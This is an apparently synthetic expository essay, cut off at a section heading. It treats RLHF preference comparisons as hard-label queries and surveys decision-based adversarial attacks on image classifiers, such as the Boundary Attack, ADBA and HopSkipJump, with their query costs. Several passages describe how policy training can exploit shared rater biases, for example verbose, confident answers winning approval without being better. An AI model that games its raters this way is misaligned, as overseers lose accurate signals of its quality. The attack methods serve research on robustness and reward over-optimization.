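# Pairwise preference comparisons as hard-label queries against human judgment

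## What a comparison reveals and how it resembles a classifier's label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers people pick. The method suits tasks such as summarizing an article or calming someone before a presentation, where nobody can write down a formula for a good result but most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one.

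Each pick gives at most one bit of information, as much as a single yes or no. Security researchers have long worked under a similar restriction, where someone sends images to a classifier and sees only the final label, not how close the decision was. With enough tries, they can still find images that the classifier gets wrong. In preference training, comparisons alone may similarly be enough to find the errors of the people doing the comparing, and it matters whether that takes thousands of answers or billions.

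### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats as canonical. The researchers started from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that only continued text, and fine-tuned it on sample answers from about 40 contractors. The contractors also served as raters, the people whose comparisons go into training or evaluation. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and the researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

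The team fitted a reward model to the rankings. This is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, higher for outputs that a rater would probably prefer. The last step trained the policy, which is the language model itself, treated as a distribution over outputs for each prompt. On 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the policy wrote an output, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards outputs with high scores. This step therefore optimized the policy for predicted approval from raters, who took no part in it.

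A ranking of nine outputs breaks down into 36 comparisons and a ranking of four into six, so 33,000 prompts would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the comparisons within a ranking are not independent. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent answers could provide. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each ranking as a unit. Counting each comparison as a separate query (one question put to the evaluator) can therefore overstate how much information the raters provided.

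Some labeling interfaces also record how strongly a rater prefers one output. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, though the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal when they trained the reward model. He cites Meta's Llama 2 as an exception, because its reward model took account of the margin between ratings. He also warns that the "chosen" output is often just the better of what the rater saw, and that both outputs may be wrong. In the September 2026 edition of his book, he describes RLHF as one of several training stages and says that AI systems now supply part of the preference data, though nobody outside the companies knows what share. He adds that the leading laboratories still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

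### What an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, so that a classifier changes its decision but people notice no change that matters. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel that a neural network labels as a piano after a tiny change to the pixels. How hard such an input is to find depends on what the attacker can observe, and the review sorts attacks by three levels of access.

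With full access to the network (the "white box" setting), an attacker can compute gradients, which show how to change every pixel at once to increase the classifier's error fastest. A few steps along the gradient are usually enough to fool the classifier. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only scores, meaning the classifier's confidence in each class, but can still estimate the gradient. For each pixel, the attacker gets a score with the pixel raised by a small amount h and another with it lowered by h from its original value, then divides the difference between the two scores by 2h. This takes two queries per pixel, so larger images need more queries, but the attacker uses the estimated gradient in the same way.

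At the lowest level, the attacker sees only a hard label, the name of the top-scoring class. A small change to one pixel almost always leaves that label unchanged, so the difference is zero and the estimate fails. Attacks that work from hard labels are called decision-based. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued that this case matters most outside the laboratory, because deployed systems rarely publish their confidence scores. Their method, the Boundary Attack, starts from an input that already has the wrong label and moves along the edge of the region where the label stays wrong.

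Li and colleagues describe another attack that needs only labels. The attacker trains a substitute network on labels obtained from the target, uses gradients to attack the substitute, and tries the resulting inputs on the target, where they often work too. RLHF has a similar structure, with the reward model as a substitute for the raters. The trainer has complete access to the reward model, including its gradients, but gets only comparisons from the raters. The trainer's access therefore depends on which of the two is considered the evaluator, and the reward model may make errors that the raters would not.

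### Size and sign

To treat raters as an evaluator with something like a score inside, one assumes an approval function f, a hidden number for each output that the rater's choices follow with some noise. The most common version is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(x) − f(y))))

When the scores are equal, the rater picks x half the time, and as x's lead grows, the probability approaches one. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift all their reward model's scores by a constant, and they set the average score of the human-written answers to zero. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

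The psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model gets to nearly the same curve from a story about perception. Each time a rater looks at an output, the impression equals f plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and the rater picks whichever impression is higher. The difference of two such errors has standard deviation σ√2, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((f(x) − f(y)) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at about 1.15 the two models agree that a gap of 1 gives 73%. They part ways in the tails: at a gap of 4, Bradley-Terry predicts an upset in 1.8% of cases and Thurstone in 0.7%. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats both as special cases of one general model in which a noise parameter sets how uncertain the answers are.

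In these models, repeating a comparison reveals how much better one output is only because the judgments are noisy. Suppose x is the better of two outputs, and raters compare them 1,000 times, independently.

| Gap f(x) − f(y) | Expected wins for x, Bradley-Terry noise | Wins for x, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 525 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 731 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 982 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 999.7 | 1,000 |

If x wins 731 comparisons and loses 269, the estimated gap is the logarithm of 731/269, which is 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.07. Without noise, all 1,000 answers would be the same, whether the gap was 0.1 or 8. Noiseless answers determine only the order of the outputs, so any rescaling of f that keeps the order would produce the same data. Even with noise, very small and very large gaps are hard to estimate. At a gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,600 answers before x's lead is two standard errors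 from an even split. At a gap of 8, x has about a 70% chance of winning all 1,000 comparisons, in which case the data put no upper limit on the gap.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, examine this last weakness. Raters will choose correctly nearly every time whether the worse output contains an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so Bradley-Terry will assign both improvements about the same size. Choice frequency measures how reliably people tell two outputs apart, not how much the difference matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay for the better of two responses, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The stated amounts clustered more tightly, with thinner tails, than Bradley-Terry implies, and a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained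 on choices. Part of that advantage comes from testing on the same kind of data that the first model was trained on, but the result is still decent evidence that the sizes inferred from choices differ from the sizes people state when asked. The objection has little effect on the approval function as defined above, because f stands for whatever drives choices, but it becomes a problem when someone adds up f across prompts and treats the total as a measure of value.

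A more practical objection is that real datasets usually hold only one comparison per pair, so the frequency of each answer can't be estimated from that pair alone. A reward model gets around this by fitting all the choices with one set of parameters, so thousands of single answers about similar pairs partly substitute for repeated answers about one pair. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, or about 100,000, and the reward models still followed the same scaling trend, with a slightly looser fit. That noise averages out because it was independent from one label to the next. Errors that most raters share do not, and more data only makes the reward model more confident in them.

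The raters in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap and every rater the same f, this rate would mean that each rater picked the better output about 84% of the time, and that the gap was roughly 1.6. Neither assumption can be quite true, since some disagreement comes from people wanting different things, but the estimate puts ordinary comparisons in the range where repeating them would be informative.

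Developers have practical reasons to collect comparisons instead of asking for scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both kinds of question on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Comparisons were usually quicker to collect and less noisy per answer, though each typically carried less information. When the noise in the comparisons was low enough, they gave more accurate final estimates than scores did.

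### A comparison as a label

The link to classifiers is now short. Fix one output r as a reference and compare everything else with it. Leaving noise aside, the answer for an output x is

sign(f(x) − f(r))

and this is a hard label with two classes, "better than r" and "worse than r". The decision boundary between them consists of all outputs that raters approve of exactly as much as r. In mathematical terms it is a level set of f, like a contour line on a map, and choosing a different reference moves the boundary to a different contour. With noise, the boundary lies where raters split evenly. Any decision-based attack that needs only a two-way label could, in principle, run against a rater in this way, provided the outputs can vary as smoothly as pixels do. Text mostly cannot, at least not directly.

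Comparing every setting with a fixed reference wastes much of what comparisons can reveal. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012), which gives error rates for optimization from comparisons, mentions the fitting of a hearing aid, in which the audiologist changes a setting and asks "better or worse?" Suppose the device has two dials, each measured from the wearer's ideal position, and approval f is minus the squared distance from the ideal. The reference setting r is (1, 0), with f = −1, and the dials currently stand at (3, 0), with f = −9. Turning the first dial from 3 to 2.9 improves f to −8.41, but both settings are far worse than r, so the label against r stays "worse" and the audiologist learns nothing. If the audiologist compares 3 with 2.9 directly, the answer is "better". With Bradley-Terry noise, the two settings would beat r about 3 times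 and 6 times in 10,000, so detecting the difference through r would take more comparisons than any wearer would sit through.

A classifier's label is informative only at the decision boundary, which an attacker must first find and then stay near. A comparison lets both points move, so it can be informative anywhere f is not flat. Comparing x with a nearby point x + δ gives the sign of the slope of f in the direction δ, and each answer rules out half of the directions in which f could be rising.

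The rater is also noisier, so smaller steps take more questions to judge. For the turn from 3 to 2.9, the wearer gives the right answer 64% of the time, and about 45 answers establish the direction at two standard errors. For a turn from 3 to 2.99, the wearer is right 51.5% of the time, and the same certainty takes about 4,500 answers. A step ten times smaller therefore needs a hundred times as many questions. An ordinary classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so an attacker doesn't have to deal with noise but also learns nothing from repeating a query. Repeating a noisy comparison does add information, and enough repetitions amount to access to score differences.

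### Where the two situations differ

An attack on a classifier tries to stay close to an original input. Brendel and colleagues, for example, define their task as changing the decision on one particular input with the smallest possible perturbation. This closeness makes the changed label a mistake, because if the picture still looks like a bagel, "piano" must be wrong. Preference training has no original whose correct label carries over to nearby outputs. It does include a penalty for distance, which in InstructGPT subtracts from the reward a multiple of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the current policy, π₀ the model from which training started, x the prompt and y the output. The average of that logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. But the penalty limits how far the policy moves from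 the starting model whether its outputs get better or worse, and an output that the starting model would almost never have written may be a trick or a much better answer.

No one in the pipeline wants the rater to err. An attacker discards every change that fails to cause a mistake, while a training algorithm keeps whatever raises predicted approval, including honest improvements, and finds errors only where they raise it too. A decision-based attack also chooses each query based on the last answer. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were of outputs from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so raters had given most of their answers before that training began. Developers can alternate between collecting comparisons and training the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent, which makes the process more like an attack, though still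 not one.

An attacker may use thousands of queries on one image, but a policy has to answer tens of thousands of prompts, most of which raters will never see, and a change that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while they trained a model on comparisons, and 27% ended with a worse loss than at the start although the average improved. A trick that works on only one output, the equivalent of a particular pattern of pixels, is therefore nearly worthless to a policy. But training can more easily find a habit that pleases raters on almost every prompt, such as greater length or a confident tone, because comparisons on all prompts provide evidence for it.

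The most consequential difference is that an attacker who knows a picture shows a bagel can verify success by reading the label, whereas a comparison doesn't show whether the winner is better on the quality being judged. The approval function can be written as f = q + b, where q is the quality the rater was asked to judge and b is everything else that sways the choice. A gap of 1 in f produces 73% wins whether it comes entirely from q or entirely from b. No number of comparisons from the same raters can separate q from b, because the data depend only on their sum. Separating them requires information from elsewhere, such as an answer key, a rater with more time or expertise, or an experimenter who planted the flaw.

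Exploitation is a gain in rater approval without a matching gain in the quality the rater was asked to judge. It does not require intent, and it includes cases where quality rises a little and approval rises a lot. It excludes errors of the reward model alone, although these are often grouped with it. Lambert gives two examples of over-optimization, the general name for pushing a proxy too far. One is verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, which are exploitation if raters really do prefer them. The other is repetition of rare words that happen to raise a reward model's output, which is not exploitation because a rater who saw the text would reject it.

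A standard test for over-optimization detects only the reward model's errors, not the raters'. In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split a set of comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Errors specific to one reward model appear as a gap between the two scores. But a bias that the raters hold is in both halves of the data, so a policy that exploits it would keep improving on both scores.

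## The Boundary Attack: searching with labels alone

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from a misclassified input, which may look nothing like the original picture, and moves it closer to the original in small steps while keeping the label wrong. Most attacks on image classifiers instead start from the original and alter it until the label changes, but an attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing from small changes to the original. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker has a working adversarial input throughout and uses each query to check whether a slightly closer one also works.

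### One step of the search

The starting point depends on the goal. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, so the attacker generates images of random noise until the classifier gives one of them a label other than the original's. In a targeted attack the wrong label has to be a particular class, and the attacker starts from a real photograph of that class. Each step then goes like this:

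1. Draw a random number for every pixel value and scale the whole set to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
2. Add it to the current image, then correct the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. This is a sideways step, along a sphere with the original at its centre.
3. Query the classifier. If the label is now right, throw the step away and draw again.
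4. If the label is still wrong, move a small fraction ε of the way towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, and the current image lies almost on it, so about half of all short sideways steps should land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attack reduces δ. If about half or more do, it increases δ. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on how often the inward steps succeed, and the search ends when ε is almost zero.

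As a rough estimate, suppose that half the sideways steps and half the inward steps succeed, so each successful inward step takes about six queries. If ε could stay at 1%, about 460 successful inward steps would bring the image to a hundredth of its starting distance, using fewer than 3,000 queries. In practice, ε has to shrink as the image gets closer, so the last small improvements take a great many queries.

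When half of the sideways steps survive, each sideways query also yields close to one bit of information, but the Boundary Attack discards most of it. On a flat boundary, a failed step implies that the opposite step would have succeeded, but the attack draws another random direction. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the attack's high query count to this neglect of past queries.

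### What it achieved, and at what price

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient-based attacks. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value for 250 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also counted how often each attack ran the network forwards (to get a prediction) and backwards (to get a gradient), averaged over 20 pictures. They gave no count for the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and moves along it.

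| Attack on ResNet-50 | Median squared change (× 10⁻⁸) | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7.5 | 7 | 37 |
| Boundary Attack | 10 | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 22 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 100 | – | – |

The table's figures are squared, so the perturbations themselves differ in size by less than it suggests. The Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than Carlini and Wagner's. It did somewhat worse on targeted attacks, where Carlini and Wagner's method found smaller perturbations on all three networks tested. But an attacker who sees only labels can evidently find perturbations nearly as small as those found with full access to the model.

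How much more computation an attack needs when it uses only labels depends on the method it is compared with. The Boundary Attack used about 38 times as many passes as Carlini and Wagner's method, which is itself slow, and about 27,000 times as many as DeepFool.

The figure of 1,200,000 is for a search that ran until it could find nothing closer, and much of that search made improvements too small for people to see. In one targeted example, the search started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the classifier still labeled the image "Dalmatian". This is a single example, so 10,000 is only an order of magnitude.

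The attack also got past defensive distillation, a defense that had defeated gradient methods. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. In defensive distillation, developers train one network at a high temperature T, train a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same T, and deploy the second with the temperature reset to 1. Its raw scores are then T times too large for the conversion, so the top class gets a probability of almost exactly 1, the others get almost exactly 0, and the gradient that an attacker would follow vanishes. The success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

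However, multiplying every score by T doesn't change which one is highest, so the labels and the boundary stay the same. When Brendel and colleagues attacked distilled networks, the median squared change rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, it slightly more than doubled, which makes the perturbation itself about 1.5 times as large. The defense had hidden the errors from gradient-based attacks but hadn't removed them. Likewise, rescaling approval would leave noiseless comparisons unchanged.

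Results on a commercial service were more mixed. Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one for recognizing brands and one for celebrities, and gave the attack only the name each model ranked highest. The perturbations were as small as on ImageNet networks for a few pictures but far larger for most, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

### Testing two directions against each other

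Later attacks recast the problem as a search for the direction in which the picture can be changed the least before its label changes. An attacker can measure the distance to the label change in a given direction by repeated halving, but this is slow, at around ten queries per direction, and most directions turn out to be useless.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that the attacker only needs to know which of two distances is shorter. Their method treats a direction as a list of plus and minus signs, one for each of the 150,528 color values in a picture. The strength r is the amount by which every value changes. In each round, the method makes two candidates from the best direction so far, flipping the signs in one block of the list for the first and in the next block for the second. It then applies each candidate at the same strength and checks the two labels. If only one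 candidate changes the label, that one is better. If both do, r is too high to separate them, and if neither does, r is too low.

Suppose the best direction so far works at r = 0.40, and both candidates also work there. At 0.20 neither works. At 0.30 the second works and the first does not, so the second becomes the new best direction, with r = 0.30. The comparison took six queries, and the attacker still knows each candidate's distance only roughly. When neither candidate works at the current best strength, the method keeps the old direction after two queries.

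A better choice of r saves more queries. If each candidate has an even chance of working at the chosen strength, and the two are independent, exactly one of them works half the time. A comparison then takes two attempts on average, with two queries each, or four queries in total. The candidates aren't independent, but on ResNet-50 the improved version of the method averaged 3.5 queries per round over 197 rounds.

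Within a budget of 10,000 queries, it changed the label for 99.3% of 1,000 pictures, with a mean of 686 queries and a median of 273. These counts are not directly comparable with the 1,200,000 queries of 2017, because the two searches stop at different points. Wang and colleagues stopped as soon as no value had to change by more than 5% of its range. If the 2017 figures use a scale from 0 to 1, as their sizes suggest, the Boundary Attack continued until the typical change was about 160 times smaller than that 5% limit.

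ADBA is closer to preference training than the Boundary Attack is, because it uses labels to build comparisons. It needs three or four labels to make a comparison that a rater gives in one answer to "which of these two is better?" However, raters are much less consistent than classifiers.

### The best attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent untargeted attacks on ordinary classifiers need very few queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the starting direction from the picture, without any queries. Classifiers tend to be sensitive to the kinds of pattern, coarse or fine, in which a picture already varies most, so the attack begins with noise of that kind. The search then flips whole patches of equal sign, so it has 6,000 to 20,000 units to decide on instead of 150,000 separate values.

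On ResNet-50, with the same 5% limit, their attack succeeded on 55% of 200 pictures within 50 queries, 97.5% within 1,000 and all of them within 3,000. It took a mean of 180 queries and a median of 39. Against four commercial image-labeling services, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of pictures, using about 20 queries on average.

Structure of this sort makes such counts possible. Even for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, a direction picked at random has roughly a one in 70 million chance of aligning even modestly with the true gradient (a cosine of 0.1, where 1 is perfect alignment). Reported counts for the same attack also vary between papers. When Liu and colleagues reran ADBA on ResNet-50, it needed 249 queries on average, while Wang and colleagues had reported 686 and 769 for its two versions. Differences in pictures, network weights or settings may account for this, so even a threefold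 gap between two papers may mean very little.

An attacker can also save queries by using a substitute network that they can fully inspect. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, take gradients from such networks and use queries to test how well each gradient applies to the target, so that a misleading one gets little weight. Xu and colleagues added momentum, which carries the search further in directions that have already worked. They tested this version on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and counted an attack as successful when the root-mean-square change was below about 3.2% of the range. With 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 30.7% of pictures without a substitute, 65.8% with one standard network as substitute and 78.8% with two.

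Preference training uses its reward model as a substitute for the human judge. Query counts from attacks without a substitute are therefore the wrong basis for estimating how many human answers the training needs, and they probably overstate the number.

Targeted attacks remain harder because the attacker has to reach one particular class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *GuidedRay* that the difficulty is mostly in finding any direction that leads there. On ImageNet, directions built from an unrelated picture reached the target class 0.5% of the time, and directions built from a picture of the target class reached it 10.1% of the time. With one such example and 5,000 queries, their attack succeeded on 40.2% of pictures. With 30 examples, it succeeded on 77.4%. These figures allow each value to change by 20% of its range, which is a lot. Still, examples of what the evaluator accepts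 can evidently replace many queries, and a developer with a stock of highly rated outputs has many such examples.

Attacks succeed much less often when the classifier has learned from adversarial inputs. In adversarial training, developers generate such inputs during training and teach the network to label them correctly, which moves the boundary. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues raised their success rate on an ordinary network from 14.4% to 81.0% by increasing the number of queries from 500 to 5,000. On an adversarially trained network, the same increase raised it from 1.9% to only 5.7%. Against such networks, Liu and colleagues' untargeted attack reached at best 22.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% on ImageNet within 1,000 queries. Two older methods reached 20.0% and 20.5% on CIFAR-10. The most likely reason such different searches had such similar success rates is that most of the images had few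 adversarial inputs nearby.

So withholding scores increases the number of queries a search needs but does not prevent it, and that number has fallen a long way since 2017. The number of nearby errors seems to matter more than how much information the evaluator returns. This finding comes from image classifiers, and it would apply to human raters only if their errors were as dense as those of an ordinary network, which none of these experiments tested.

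A service can also watch for attacks, because a search produces long runs of nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested a detector on 20 query sequences per attack. On average, it recognized attacks within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A developer who pays raters to answer the queries doesn't face this obstacle.

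### The same searches with human answers

We can convert these counts into working time by assuming a person needs 10 seconds to name the main object in a picture and 60 seconds to read two short answers and pick one. Both times are guesses, and long or technical answers would take far longer.

| Search | Queries | At 10 seconds | At 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, median picture | 39 | 6.5 minutes | 39 minutes |
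| Wang and colleagues, mean | 686 | 1.9 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Boundary Attack, Dalmatian example | 10,000 | 28 hours | 167 hours |
| Boundary Attack, run to the end | 1,200,000 | 3,333 hours | 20,000 hours |

At 60 seconds each, 10,000 judgments would take one person about four working weeks. Making 1,200,000 judgments would take that person ten years, or a team of 40 about three months. The upper estimate for the number of comparisons in Ouyang and colleagues' dataset is also 1,200,000, so a full run of the Boundary Attack on a single picture would use as many answers as a major training project collected for 33,000 prompts. The searches that need fewer judgments would take an afternoon or two.

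These times assume that people answer as consistently as a classifier, which they don't. The Boundary Attack keeps its current image right at the boundary, where a noisy rater's answer is close to random. One mistaken "still wrong" would move the search to a point where the label is in fact right, and every later step would build on the mistake. Repeating each question helps, but at a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.1 it takes about 1,600 answers to be reasonably sure of one comparison. Repeating every query that many times would turn 10,000 queries into 16 million.

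We also can't estimate the number of queries for a training run by multiplying up from a single picture. For the 31,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' policy training, 39 queries per prompt would total 1.2 million, 10,000 would total 310 million, and 1,200,000 would total 37 billion. The estimate varies by a factor of 30,000 depending on the attack, and it has a bigger problem than the choice of attack.

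An attack starts over on every image, whereas training pools evidence across prompts. If raters show a weakness on almost every prompt, training could therefore find it with far less than one query per prompt on average. A weakness that shows up on only a handful of prompts might appear in too few comparisons to stand out from the noise, even in a dataset of millions.

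## HopSkipJump and PopSkipJump: finding a direction from yes-or-no answers

The Boundary Attack discards its failed steps, but *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them. The attacker makes a batch of small random changes to a picture, records the label after each one, and combines the answers into an estimate of the gradient. The estimate is simple enough that we can work out how useful a yes-or-no answer is compared with an exact number, and what happens when some of the answers are wrong. Both matter when the answers come from human raters, who often disagree.

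### One round of HopSkipJump

For a picture x, let S(x) be the highest score the classifier gives any wrong class minus the score it gives the right one. S is zero on the boundary. The attacker sees only the sign of S, φ(x), which is +1 when the classifier's label is wrong and −1 when it is right. As in the Boundary Attack, the search starts from an image the classifier already mislabels.

Each round begins with a binary search for the boundary. The attack queries the image halfway between the current image and the original. If the label is still wrong, the boundary lies closer to the original, and otherwise it lies closer to the current image. Each query halves the remaining interval. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, about 15 queries give the precision that Chen and colleagues chose.

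From the boundary point x, the attacker draws B random directions u_1 to u_B, each of length one, and queries the classifier at x + δu_b for each of them, where δ is a small distance. The estimate of the gradient's direction is

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

Probes that leave the label wrong are averaged as they are, and those that restore the right label have their direction reversed first. The number of probes, B, is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number, so round 25 uses 500.

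The attacker then takes a step in the estimated direction, deeper into the region of wrong labels, and halves the step until it ends at a wrong label. The next binary search moves the image back towards the original until it reaches the boundary. If the estimate was good, this point is closer to the original than the previous one. Chen and colleagues proved that with exact gradients the rounds converge to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. From there, no small move along the boundary brings the image closer to the original, although a closer image with a wrong label may exist elsewhere.

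### Why the answers add up to a direction

Suppose the gradient points due east, so the boundary runs north to south through x. A probe of 0.6 east and 0.8 south keeps the wrong label and contributes (0.6, −0.8). A probe of 0.6 west and 0.8 south restores the correct label, so it contributes its reverse, (0.6, 0.8). The sum is (1.2, 0), which points due east. The eastward part of every contribution is positive, because the answer changes sign whenever the eastward part of the probe does. The north-south part doesn't affect the answer, so it is positive as often as negative and tends to cancel.

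Real boundaries curve, and a probe that runs almost along the boundary can end up on the unexpected side. Chen and colleagues put a limit on the resulting bias. If L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes from place to place, and d is the number of pixel values, then the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x)‖²)

This goes to 1 as δ shrinks. The proof divides the probe directions into three regions. In a cap around the gradient, the slope outweighs any curvature and the answer must be +1. In the opposite cap, it must be −1. In the band between them, curvature might determine the answer. The band gets thinner as δ shrinks, but in high dimensions most random directions lie close to it, so the attacker has to shrink δ in proportion to 1/d to keep the bound the same.

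Even without bias, an estimate from a finite number of probes is off by chance. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, worked out by how much:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(n a²))

Here n is the number of probes and a is the average amount that one probe contributes along the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues draw the probes from a normal distribution, so each probe's component along the gradient is a standard normal number z, in units of the probe's typical size. If the answers are noiseless and x is on the boundary, the contribution is z times its sign, or |z|. The average of |z| is √(2/π), about 0.80, so a² = 2/π.

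The rest of the formula comes from adding up the contributions. After n probes, the sum's component along the gradient is na. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the component is the total of n random steps of typical size one, so it is about √n from zero. By Pythagoras, these sideways errors have a combined length of √((d − 1)n). The cosine is na divided by the length of the whole sum, √(n²a² + (d − 1)n), and this simplifies to the formula above.

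The table gives the result for d = 1,000, along with two ways of using exact slopes. A slope is the rate at which S rises in the direction of a probe.

| Probes | Cosine, yes-or-no answers | Cosine, exact slopes averaged the same way | Cosine, exact slopes fitted by least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

For small steps, the gain from moving in the estimated direction is the gain from moving along the true gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A hundred yes-or-no answers in a 1,000-dimensional space therefore provide about a quarter of the best possible gain. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction almost never reaches a cosine of 0.1, but the first 100 probes of HopSkipJump should give about 0.14.

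The third column uses the same averaging estimator, but replaces the sign with the exact slope. The slope in the direction of a probe is proportional to z, so each probe contributes z² along the gradient, which averages 1. The sideways steps still have a typical size of 1. So a² rises from 2/π to 1, which reduces the number of probes the attacker needs by a factor of only π/2, or about 1.57.

Averaging wastes much of the information in exact slopes. A thousand slopes in a thousand independent directions determine the gradient completely, because they form a system of linear equations with one solution. Averaging the same number of yes-or-no answers gives a cosine of 0.62 with the true gradient, and reaching 0.99 takes about 77,000 answers. If the signs are noiseless, an attacker can also do better than averaging by fitting a flat surface that separates the +1 probes from the −1 probes. When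 n is far below d, though, even a least-squares fit to exact slopes achieves a cosine of only about √(n/d), which is 1.25 times what averaging the signs gives. Attacks on large pictures are almost always in that range, which helps explain why hiding the scores protects a classifier so little.

### Results at fixed budgets

Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on ResNet classifiers, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the median straight-line distance between the altered picture and the original, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

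| Task and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label: Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label: HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label: Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label: HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen wrong label: Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
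| ImageNet, chosen wrong label: HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On all three tasks, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On ImageNet, a distance of 2.30 means that each pixel value typically changes by 0.6% of its range. When any wrong label counted as success, HopSkipJump's advantage narrowed between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. On handwritten digits, the two attacks were nearly equal at 20,000 queries, with distances of 1.48 and 1.50. When the attacker needed one particular wrong label on ImageNet, the advantage kept growing, but even HopSkipJump took tens of thousands of queries to make the change invisible.

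Later attacks need far fewer queries than HopSkipJump. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood et al., 2021) surveyed them and singled out SurFree, which finds an adversarial input with 500 queries or fewer. But HopSkipJump's estimator is easier to apply to raters than those of most newer attacks, which rely on special properties of images.

The attacker needs the binary search only because a label is uninformative away from the boundary. By the formula for a, if the attacker's starting distance from the boundary equals the typical size of a probe's component along the gradient, the attacker needs 2.7 times as many probes as on the boundary. At twice that distance, the attacker needs 55 times as many. When a rater compares x + δu with x, every output is on its own boundary, so the attacker could skip the binary search. The probes in a batch also don't depend on one another's answers, so a hundred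 raters could each answer one at the same time.

### When some answers are wrong

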